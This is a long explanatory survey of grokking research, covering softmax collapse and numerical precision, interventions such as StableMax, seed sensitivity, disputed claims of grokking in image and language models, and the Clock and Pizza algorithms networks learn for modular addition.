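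In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss spikes of the slingshot mechanism to the leftover gradients. The spikes vanished when the team computed the loss in 64-bit precision. On modular division, test accuracy rose with each spike, so rounding errors can sometimes help a network generalise.

### Why the logits keep growing

Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a logit 5 higher than the other. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−5)), or about 0.007. Doubling both logits cuts the loss to about 0.00005. Multiplying the original logits by 3.5 raises the difference to 17.5, and the loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

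In a ReLU network without bias terms, enlarging all the weights by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimisation. They compared the direction of actual training updates with this scaling direction in MLPs and a one-layer transformer. Soon after the networks had fitted their data, the two directions became closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean identical directions).

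Prieto and colleagues argue that grokking tasks reach this stage quickly because they are easy to memorise. For addition modulo 113, the network normally receives each number as a list of 113 digits, one of them a 1 and the rest 0. When they gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. The codes did not reveal the order of the numbers, so the network still had to discover how to add. The delay therefore depends on how a task is presented, although the shorter codes may affect more than how easy the task is to memorise.

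### Weight decay as a brake on the logits

Weight decay directly opposes naive loss minimisation. At first, scaling up the weights lowers the training loss by more than it raises the weight penalty, so the weights grow. Eventually the two effects balance, and only a change in the direction of the weights can still lower the sum of the loss and the penalty. According to Prieto and colleagues, this is when the network starts to generalise.

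Unlike in *Omnigrok*, weight decay only has to limit the growth of the logits, and no particular norm is special.

But weight decay doesn't always prevent rounding errors. AdamW's steps stay large until the gradient is about as small as the optimiser's constant ε. Barron and colleagues calculate that the margin m settles near ln(1/ε), because the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−m). With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, slightly above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay γ = 1, their networks averaged 94% test accuracy with the standard 32-bit loss and 100% with a corrected formula that avoids the rounding error.

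### Preventing the collapse

Prieto and colleagues' main experiments used no weight decay. They first varied the precision of the softmax in an MLP with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113. When the network trained on 40% of the addition table, test accuracy did not improve even in 64-bit arithmetic. With more data, the network began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in. The more bits the softmax used (16, 32 or 64), the later collapse came and the higher the test accuracy the network reached.

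Their second intervention, StableMax, replaces the exponential e^x in softmax with a function that grows and shrinks much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

For logits of 9, −9 and −9, this gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct answer gets a probability of 10/10.2, or 98%, and the loss is about 0.02 instead of zero. With StableMax, the MLP grokked when trained on 40% of the addition table, where standard softmax had left it at chance. It also grokked on sparse parity. Its weight norm increased substantially, as in other networks that grok without weight decay.

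Besides avoiding rounding, StableMax keeps the gradient much stronger as the logits grow, because its loss falls far more slowly than cross-entropy. That may be why it succeeded where 64-bit arithmetic failed. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps of gradient descent. Optimisers that magnify small gradients can be much faster, but the estimate suggests that exact arithmetic alone would not be enough to make every stalled run grok.

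The corrected formula of Barron and colleagues allows a cleaner test because it changes only the rounding in the cross-entropy loss. They trained an MLP without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard loss, test accuracy reached 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margin hit the 32-bit limit. With the corrected loss, it kept rising to 85%. This is good evidence that rounding errors can halt or reverse generalisation once it has begun, but it doesn't show that fixing them is enough to start generalisation in a network stuck at chance.

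### Removing the scaling direction

The third intervention targets the growth of the logits directly. At each step, Prieto and colleagues took the gradient g and subtracted the part that points along the current weights w:

g_⊥ = g − ((w · g)/(w · w)) w.

The remaining gradient can turn the weight vector but not simply lengthen it. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113, without weight decay, reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. An MLP trained this way on modular addition generalised sooner than with the best weight decay setting the researchers found, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

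This shows that growth in the direction of the weights contributes heavily to the delay on these tasks. It is less clear whether large logits or large weights are responsible. Small steps at right angles to the weights barely change their norm, so the method resembles *Omnigrok*'s norm clamp, which also removed the delay from modular addition.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two. Truong, who leads the Hanoi group, returned to the network from its clamp experiments and divided the logits by a constant τ before computing the loss. This makes the logits smaller without affecting the weight norm. The table gives median times for addition modulo 59:

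| Norm relative to its natural value | τ | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 3,450 |

The time to memorise stayed between 175 and 200 steps. When the logits at the larger norm were the same size as those at the natural norm, 83% of the extra delay disappeared (89% for addition modulo 97). With cross-entropy, a large norm therefore delays generalisation mostly by making the logits large.

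Rounding played no part in this delay. None of the training examples had collapsed at 1.15 times the natural norm, and a run with 64-bit numbers took about as long. Large logits evidently slow learning well before they cause rounding errors.

At 1.25 times the natural norm, rounding errors sped up generalisation, the opposite of the effect Prieto and colleagues describe. With 32-bit numbers, 31% of the examples collapsed and the network generalised after about 25,000 steps, whereas with 64-bit numbers it had not generalised after 60,000. The Hanoi group had included this norm when fitting an exponential law to its clamped networks, so the upper end of that law may partly reflect rounding errors. Truong now fits the law only up to 1.15 times the natural norm.

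### Where rounding is not the explanation

Softmax collapse cannot occur with squared-error loss, which uses no softmax and penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, yet networks trained with it still grok. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov trained a two-layer network with squared error, plain gradient descent on the whole training set and no regularisation, and it grokked. Truong also found that a larger norm lengthens the time to generalise with squared error, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 for cross-entropy. The size of the logits could not explain the delay with squared error, because the targets largely determine that size.

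Prieto and colleagues accept that squared error prevents the logits from growing without limit, and use this to explain why shallow networks trained with it can grok without weight decay. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, and softmax collapse cannot explain this failure.

Rounding may cause some delays as well as stalled runs. Prieto and colleagues trained an MLP with cross-entropy on 200 handwritten digits, with starting weights 100 times the standard size. Nearly all the training examples collapsed from the start. The network never recovered without weight decay, but with it the weights shrank, fewer examples collapsed and test accuracy rose. This could help explain why *Omnigrok*'s delay on digits was milder with cross-entropy than with squared error.

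None of this explains why the solution a network finds is a general rule. Prieto and colleagues suggest that gradient descent leads to grokking unless collapse stops it, but that tendency still needs an explanation, such as a preference for efficient circuits. Their methods also helped little on ordinary tasks. StableMax lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 69.3% to 65.9%. The gradient projection made little difference on ImageNet, but raised accuracy on the smaller CIFAR-100 image set from 60.0% to 62.7%.

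### When the same run ends differently

Rounding can also affect grokking at random. A computer that splits a long sum among several processor threads adds the terms in a different order, which can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 0.00000005) + 0.00000005 equals 1, but 1 + (0.00000005 + 0.00000005) equals about 1.00000012.

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (July 2026), Yoshiyuki Ootani tested whether such differences matter in a transformer with 11,856 parameters, trained on addition modulo 10. Each run had a seed, a number that fixed the random split and order of the data. Ootani repeated every run with the same seed and starting weights, changing only the number of threads or the type of processor. A run counted as grokking if it reached 70% test accuracy.

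| Change | Seeds | Grokked before | Grokked after | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread to 4 threads | 300 | 74 | 81 | 49 |
| CPU to GPU | 100 | 86 | 85 | 19 |

With four threads instead of one, one run's best accuracy fell from 80% to zero, while another's rose from 25% to 100%. These changes affected which runs grokked but had no detectable effect on how many did, whereas softmax collapse pushes runs in a consistent direction.

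The exact number of changed outcomes depends on the 70% threshold. Addition modulo 10 has only 100 possible sums, so a few test answers can decide whether a run counts. The networks also generalised only shortly after they memorised. Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are as sensitive.

Ootani also describes three apparent discoveries that further tests contradicted. Using more threads had seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a GPU had seemed to cut it to 45%, but both effects vanished when Ootani compared runs with matching seeds. The third apparent discovery was that the network could not learn (a × b + c × d) modulo 10. Ootani blames the choice of seeds for this one too, but the network had failed with all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the possible examples. It succeeded when trained on 40%, so the mistake was to generalise from one amount of data.

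### How many runs a claim needs

How much the time to generalise varies between seeds depends on the experiment. Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each and found that it typically varied by 8%. The largest variation was 18%, in a setting close to the point where networks stop grokking within the time available. But in Mehendale and Chopra's experiment, the slowest transformer that grokked took more than three times as long as the fastest under the same settings.

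One carefully checked run can show that something is possible, such as a network grokking while its weight norm grows. But to show that a change speeds up or prevents grokking, researchers need to compare success rates over many seeds, using the same seeds in both conditions. With ten seeds, Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise. By that standard, the Hanoi group's clamp experiments, with 16 matched runs per condition, are much stronger evidence than its single-run comparison of activation functions.

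Researchers who report that a network failed to grok without weight decay also need to give the numerical precision of the loss. With a 32-bit loss, softmax collapse may have stopped a network that would otherwise have kept improving.

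## Claims that ordinary image and language models grok

Outside arithmetic, researchers have mostly produced grokking by using less training data or larger initial weights. Some still argue that it is common in ordinary training. They often use "grokking" to mean something other than a late rise in accuracy on ordinary unseen examples, so the strength of their case depends on what counts as fitting the training data and what has to improve afterwards.

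### Image networks that become robust late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) make the broadest claim in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They trained image classifiers from standard starting weights without weight decay. These included a convolutional network, trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections of small photographs, and ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks learned to classify ordinary test images without a long delay, so they did not grok in the usual sense.

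Their accuracy did improve late on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. After each training update, Humayun and colleagues used the network's gradients to find small changes to the test images that would raise its loss. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 began to classify the altered images correctly after about 10,000 steps. By about 200,000 steps, it did almost as well on them as on the originals. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. They also observed it in a 12-layer transformer that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works, where they altered the embeddings instead of the text.

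Some of this robustness could be an artefact, because an attack that follows gradients fails when the gradients vanish. Softmax collapse, which is more likely without weight decay, could make a network look robust even if other attacks would fool it. Humayun and colleagues also used Auto-Attack, a set of attacks designed to test robustness more reliably, on a network that generalised late, and found that the network's robustness still rose. This makes an artefact less likely in that network, but one is still possible in the experiments with photographs.

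### Counting linear regions

Humayun and colleagues explain late robustness by how a network divides up the space of possible images. A ReLU neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so each neuron has a boundary in this space between the images that activate it and those that don't. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions, and the network is a linear function within each region. If many boundaries lie close to an image, a small change to the image can alter how the network computes its answer.

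Counting the regions exactly is impractical for large networks, so the researchers counted the boundaries near each image. They usually moved 0.005 away from the image in both directions along 25 random perpendicular lines, which gave 50 nearby points. The local complexity around the image is the number of neurons that were on at some of these points and off at others.

Local complexity typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network's answer switches from one class to another. In a network that started with enlarged weights and was trained on handwritten digits, two areas near such a switch contained about 123,000 and 88,000 regions late in training, while two areas of the same size further away contained about 33,000 and 32,000.

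This explanation is plausible because a small alteration is less likely to change the answer when few boundaries lie near the image. But the main evidence that the movement causes robustness is that the movement comes first. Humayun and colleagues do not know why the boundaries move so late in training.

### What "always" covers

The experiments support the claim that late generalisation or late robustness follows whenever the boundaries migrate in this way. That is narrower than the paper's title, which suggests that every deep network groks, because the boundaries don't always migrate. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using averages over each batch of examples, prevented or greatly delayed late robustness on CIFAR-10. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet collection, local complexity kept rising.

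Humayun and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-18, to see the effect. This is a serious limitation for a claim about ordinary training, since by their own account modern, high-performing networks "nearly universally employ" batch normalisation.

Delayed robustness is also a much broader notion than delayed test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues ask whether a network with no late jump in test accuracy might show one on some other set of examples. This condition is easy to meet, because a network may well keep improving at something after its test accuracy levels off. Late robustness may also have a different cause from late generalisation. On digits, raising the weight decay γ from 0 to 1 made robustness emerge later, whereas stronger weight decay usually makes networks generalise sooner in modular arithmetic.

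ResNet-18 can grok in the strict sense on a suitable task. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used their theory of modular arithmetic to design a data set that would make the network grok, and it generalised late. Depth alone therefore doesn't rule out grokking, although the effect weakened as they added layers to a transformer. Because the task was designed to produce grokking, the result cannot show how often grokking happens with photographs.

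### Multi-step reasoning in a small transformer

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues give the clearest case of strict grokking in a standard language-model design. They trained an 8-layer transformer of the same type as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and set weight decay to 0.1. The training data were invented facts about 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 random relations, for a total of 40,000 basic facts.

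The training set also contained conclusions that follow from two basic facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year in which Barack's wife was born. The network had to give the answer without writing out the intermediate step. Wang and colleagues tested it on conclusions that were not in the training set. The main run used about 274,000 training conclusions, or 7.2 for each basic fact available to derive them.

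The network had learned over 99% of its training data by about step 14,000, but until then its accuracy on new conclusions never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, which, at 512 examples per step, amounts to more than 1,000 passes through the data.

The delay depended on the ratio of conclusions to basic facts. With 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues fixed the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. They conclude that grokking depends on a critical data distribution, not a critical data size.

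Circuit efficiency can explain this result. A network that memorises has to store every basic fact and every conclusion, or 8.2 items per basic fact in the main run. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one in its lower layers for the first step and one in its upper layers for the second. Adding entities increases the storage needed by both networks in proportion, but adding conclusions mainly increases the storage needed for memorising. In modular addition, the general rule takes a fixed amount of storage, so a larger training set has the same effect as a higher ratio of conclusions to basic facts, and the two accounts agree.

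Wang and colleagues found this two-stage structure by replacing activations inside the trained network with those from another example and checking whether the prediction changed. They had left 5% of the basic facts out of all the training conclusions. The network learned these facts but could not combine them with one another, even after 2 million training steps. The two-stage structure explains this failure, because the upper layers apparently store only facts that served as the second step of a training conclusion.

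The network did not have this problem when it had to compare two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It grokked this task and generalised to facts that had not appeared in any training comparison. Even a network with near-perfect accuracy on one test set may therefore have learned a rule that works for only some of the facts it has stored.

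The idea of a critical data size also transfers poorly from arithmetic to text. In experiments on film reviews, Zhu and colleagues found that larger models needed more data, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite for modular addition. Below the critical size, models trained on the reviews still reached about 67% accuracy, well above chance, so the threshold did not separate pure memorising from generalising.

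### Benchmarks and a model with seven billion parameters

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict web text and other documents. They compared the model's loss on samples of that text with its answers to benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and a specialised scientific field, using 10,000 samples and 10,000 questions for each area.

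Li and colleagues counted a text sample as memorised once its loss stayed low and close to its final value. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it on the benchmarks.

Li and colleagues found no grokking across the data as a whole. The model's loss stabilised at different times for different groups of text samples, and its performance on related questions improved later still. The delay was longer for samples the model learned later. They call this pattern local grokking. The model had to memorise many more samples before its benchmark scores rose in mathematics and programming than in the other two areas.

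"Memorised" has an unusual meaning here, because OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once, and its loss on a passage could already be low before it was trained on that passage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have counted this as generalisation. The delay they measured is therefore partly a delay between two kinds of generalisation, predicting new text and answering questions.

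Their method of grouping the questions also makes the improvement look sudden. They sorted questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's accuracy has to rise around that time. They then paired these groups with text samples on similar topics. The pairs show that some abilities arrive after the loss on related text has settled, but not that learning the text started a slow change that later produced the ability.

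Measurements inside the model give better evidence for a hidden change. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a piece of text to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of samples had levelled off, the samples' routes through the experts became more alike. The average difference between routes had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, depending on the area. But the correlations were based on at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

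### Grammar in early pre-training

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li and colleagues' study because fine-tuning may have produced some of the gains and because the study had no held-out split of the data. They used grammar to create a substitute for a held-out split. They trained models with 35, 60 or 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, such as one containing "this sketch" and another containing "this sketches", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

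Muckatira and colleagues called a pair exposed if the key phrase from either sentence appeared word for word in the training text. In three runs of the 60-million-parameter model, the exposed pairs reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before the others, depending on the run and the grammatical pattern. The lag was usually longer than random splits of the same size would produce.

These lags come from five of the benchmark's 67 patterns. The models learned 19 patterns too early to measure a lag and never reached 80% on another 27. Further exclusions left six, one of which showed no lag.

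The models handled familiar phrases correctly before unfamiliar ones, which is weak evidence of memorising followed by generalising. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, so they may be easier regardless of exposure, and random splits don't control for this. Some phrases also counted as exposed although they appeared in training only near the end of the 2,000 steps. Above all, the training loss was still falling, so the models had not yet fitted their training data. Muckatira and colleagues sensibly call the effect an analogue of grokking.

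### A warning sign on three tasks

Another claim of universality concerns the process that leads up to grokking. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, argues that the same geometric signal precedes it on different tasks. The signal measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu takes one step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B, which leads to weights θ_AB. Taking the steps in the opposite order leads to θ_BA. The commutator defect is

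D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights and η is the step size. If neither step changes the gradient for the other batch, the order makes no difference and D is zero. A large D means that the loss surface curves strongly nearby. Xu dates the start of the signal to the first step at which D is above 20 and more than ten times its early level.

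Xu had already studied this signal in modular arithmetic and now added two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and reports how many are open at each point. Xu trained transformers on 2,048 SCAN commands or 50 bracket strings, with a weight decay of 1 and a range of learning rates. Xu then fitted the formula

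lead time = C × (grokking time)^a,

where the lead time is the number of steps between the start of the signal and grokking. The exponent a was 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Xu writes that exponents above 1 on all three tasks suggest "a universal property of the grokking transition", with proportionally earlier warnings in slower runs.

The exponents are weak evidence for this, because the lead time is calculated from the grokking time. Suppose the signal always appeared at step 1,000. Networks that grokked at steps 2,000 and 100,000 would then have lead times of 1,000 and 99,000 steps. Fitting Xu's formula to these two runs gives an exponent of 1.17, even though the signal contains no information about when either network will grok.

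The formula also fails for the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000. With Xu's fitted values, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, so the signal would have had to appear before training began. For Dyck, the standard error of the exponent is 0.10, so 1.13 is not clearly different from 1. An earlier fit to three learning rates gave 0.91.

The signal came before grokking in almost every run, but its timing did not reliably predict when grokking would happen. At one learning rate on Dyck, it appeared at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500 in three runs. The run with the earliest signal grokked last, at step 44,000, and the run with the latest signal grokked first, at step 29,000. In modular arithmetic, D also rose 30- to 50-fold in networks without weight decay that never grokked, so a large rise alone does not show that a network will generalise.

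Xu's interventions provide more direct evidence about causes, but their effects differed between tasks. Pushing the weights once in the direction that increases D roughly halved the time to grok on Dyck, had no effect on modular arithmetic and stopped the SCAN network from grokking within the time available. Suppressing the parts of the gradient outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This is consistent with Xu's theory, but removing much of the gradient could slow almost any kind of learning.

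Xu also measured how concentrated the changes in the weights were in a single direction. In modular arithmetic and Dyck, they became less concentrated before the network grokked, but on SCAN they kept becoming more concentrated even after it had grokked. If Xu had tested only the first two tasks, the drop in concentration before grokking might also have looked universal. The pattern found in the commutator defect could likewise fail to hold on a fourth task, since all three tasks are artificial and the largest network had about 1.5 million parameters.

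### Is grokking worth explaining?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is an edge case with little direct relevance to practical applications. Their reasons are that it occurs mainly on small algorithmic data sets, that producing it on other data has required greatly enlarged starting weights, and that it often looks sudden because researchers plot accuracy instead of loss.

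Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explanations that apply only to grokking and offer no wider insight, but they don't conclude that researchers should stop studying it. They want researchers to use phenomena like grokking to test broad theories of deep learning, and to adopt practices from the natural sciences, such as registering predictions in advance. They credit work on grokking with producing better ways to measure hidden progress during training and with drawing attention to rounding errors in softmax.

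Whether the results from image and language models rebut the criticism that grokking is irrelevant to ordinary models depends on how grokking is defined. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that it has no strict definition, though researchers generally look for near-perfect training accuracy, a long gap between fitting the training data and generalizing, and an abrupt improvement in test performance.

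| Study | Had the network fitted its training data? | What improved later |
|---|---|---|
| Humayun and colleagues, photographs | Yes | Accuracy on adversarial images |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, over 99% | Accuracy on new conclusions |
| Li and colleagues | Its loss had settled on some samples | Answers to benchmark questions |
| Muckatira and colleagues | No | Grammar in phrases absent from the training text |

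All four count as grokking if the term means that one ability improves well after a related one. If it means a late rise in accuracy on unseen examples of the training task, only the second clearly qualifies, and its invented facts resemble algorithmic data more than ordinary text. Jeffares and van der Schaar's description of grokking as an edge case therefore still holds on this second, stricter definition.

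The best reply defends artificial tasks instead of claiming that grokking is everywhere. Wang and colleagues argued a year earlier that understanding a controlled setting well is worth more than drawing conclusions closer to practice from poorly controlled data. The pre-training studies support their point, because it is hard to establish which examples in web text a model has effectively seen, whereas an addition table can be split exactly into training and test examples. Jeffares and van der Schaar would largely accept this defence, provided researchers then test whether an explanation developed on an addition table also holds outside it.

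## Do different networks learn the same algorithm for modular addition?

The modular addition table is small enough for researchers to work out how a trained network computes it. This makes the task a good test of the other claim of universality, that different networks trained on the same task learn the same solution. Nearly all the networks discussed here give the right answers, so this section compares how they compute them.

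### Strong and weak universality

The claim of universality comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what networks compute by examining their parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. In four different image networks, they had found neurons that respond to curves and others that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine patterns, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

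If the universality claim holds in its strongest sense, researchers could catalogue circuits once and recognise them in every new network. Olah and colleagues also describe intermediate cases, where only some findings carry over between networks. For modular addition, the strong version of the claim is that every network contains the same circuit, and the weak version is that networks share a family of circuits whose details vary. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues studied count against the strong version, because each used its own set of rotation speeds. Most of the later dispute is about how broad the family has to be.

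### Addition as rotation

In the method that Nanda and colleagues found, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. With p = 7 and k = 1, they are 51.4° apart. To add 3 and 6, the network combines the angles 154° and 309°. The total is 463°, or 103° after a full turn, which is the angle of 2, and 9 mod 7 is 2.

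The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so it adds the angles using two trigonometric identities:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

The final layer then gives each possible answer c a logit of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle separates the answers poorly. With p = 113, the nearest wrong answer gets a logit only 0.0015 lower than the right one. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds up their waves, which agree only at the right answer. The table shows the logits for 3 + 6 modulo 7:

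| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of the 56 possible frequencies for p = 113 (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of waves at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else from the logits lowered it by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the network depends on the five frequencies and little else.

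### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the network's loss when they kept only the five frequencies in its logits. This restricted loss began to fall while the ordinary test loss was still flat. This early fall, like the rise in training loss when they removed the same frequencies, shows that the circuit was forming well before test accuracy improved.

They call the plateau the circuit formation phase and the stage after it cleanup. Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Until then, the memorised part of the logits had outweighed the output of a circuit that could already partly add.

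The timing may differ in other networks. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Andrey Gromov trained a two-layer network without weight decay and saw no periodic structure while it was overfitting. The structure appeared as the network grokked.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the Clock and described a second method, the Pizza. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Attention, which sets how much weight a transformer gives each input, can multiply two inputs, as the Clock requires. When they held the attention weights constant, attention could only add the two embeddings and pass on the sum, but the network still learned the task.

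A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| from the centre. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the direction of the midpoint. That direction corresponds to half the required angle. The network doubles it using an approximation,

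|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which needs only absolute values, and ReLU neurons compute these easily. For each frequency, the two methods produce these logits:

Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor lowers a Pizza network's confidence when adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 7, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 both equal 2, but at frequency 1 the factor is 0.22 for the first sum and 0.90 for the second. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Other frequencies make up for this. At twice the frequency, for example, 1 and 7 land on the same point.

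Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. A Pizza network adds the embeddings first, so the responses should be identical. In their example, the similarity was 99%, compared with 33% in the network with ordinary attention. The second measurement, distance irrelevance, measures how much the logits of the correct answers vary among input pairs with the same difference a − b. It was 0.17 in the Pizza network, where the difference explained most of the variation, and 0.85 in the Clock network.

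They then varied the attention gradually between constant and ordinary. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. A single design choice can therefore change the algorithm without affecting accuracy, which is a problem for the strong version of universality.

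However, the comparison covers a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had clearly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. Their test for circles was strict and looked only at the embeddings, so some of the excluded networks may still have used a related method. Deep networks can also have circular embeddings. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found a ring of numbers in the embedding of a 48-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 97.

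### A solution written down by hand

Gromov showed that one can write down a working network of this family without any training. The network has no embedding, and its single hidden layer squares its inputs. Each hidden neuron has one frequency and three phases:

weight from input a: cos(ωa + φ₁)

weight from input b: cos(ωb + φ₂)

weight to output c: cos(ωc + φ₃), with φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Squaring the sum of the first two cosines produces the wave in a + b that the network needs, along with unneeded waves in 2a, 2b and a − b. The condition on the phases makes the a + b waves line up across neurons. The other waves still have phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they mostly cancel when the network has enough neurons.

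Gradient descent and AdamW both found weights close to this formula, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained networks were more accurate than hand-built ones of the same width, because training tuned their phases to cancel the unwanted waves better than the random phases in the hand-built networks did. The formula also extends to tasks such as a² + b². Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although a network of the same design can learn it.

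A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), explains why training might favour this solution. If a network of Gromov's design has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and separates the right answer from the wrong ones by the largest possible margin, then every neuron must follow the cosine formula and the network must use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The theorem measures the margin relative to an unusual norm of the weights, so it does not describe ordinary weight decay exactly.

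The shape of the waves depends on the activation function. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of trained ReLU networks look more like square waves than cosines. Square input waves also gave higher accuracy than cosines in hand-built ReLU networks, but cosines did better when the neurons squared their inputs. Even the networks closest to Gromov's formula therefore share a general pattern but not the same weights.

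### How a neuron gets its frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. They studied networks with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies. A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all 11. For each frequency, let φ be the phase of its wave in the neuron's input weights and ψ the phase in its output weights. Both inputs share the same weights in these networks, so Gromov's condition becomes 2φ = ψ. The mismatch is

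D = 2φ − ψ.

For neurons that square their inputs and start from small weights, He and colleagues proved that a frequency's growth rate depends on cos D, while training gradually brings D to zero. A frequency with D = 0 grows twice as fast as an equally strong one with D = 60°. Stronger frequencies also grow faster, so a small early lead increases until one frequency dominates the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting weights largely determine which frequency dominates.

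The theory convincingly explains why each neuron specialises, but not how many frequencies the whole network uses. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, every frequency dominates at least one neuron. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues also had 512 neurons in its hidden layer, yet it kept only five of 56 frequencies. The theory also assumes training on the whole addition table, which leaves no unseen examples on which generalisation could be delayed.

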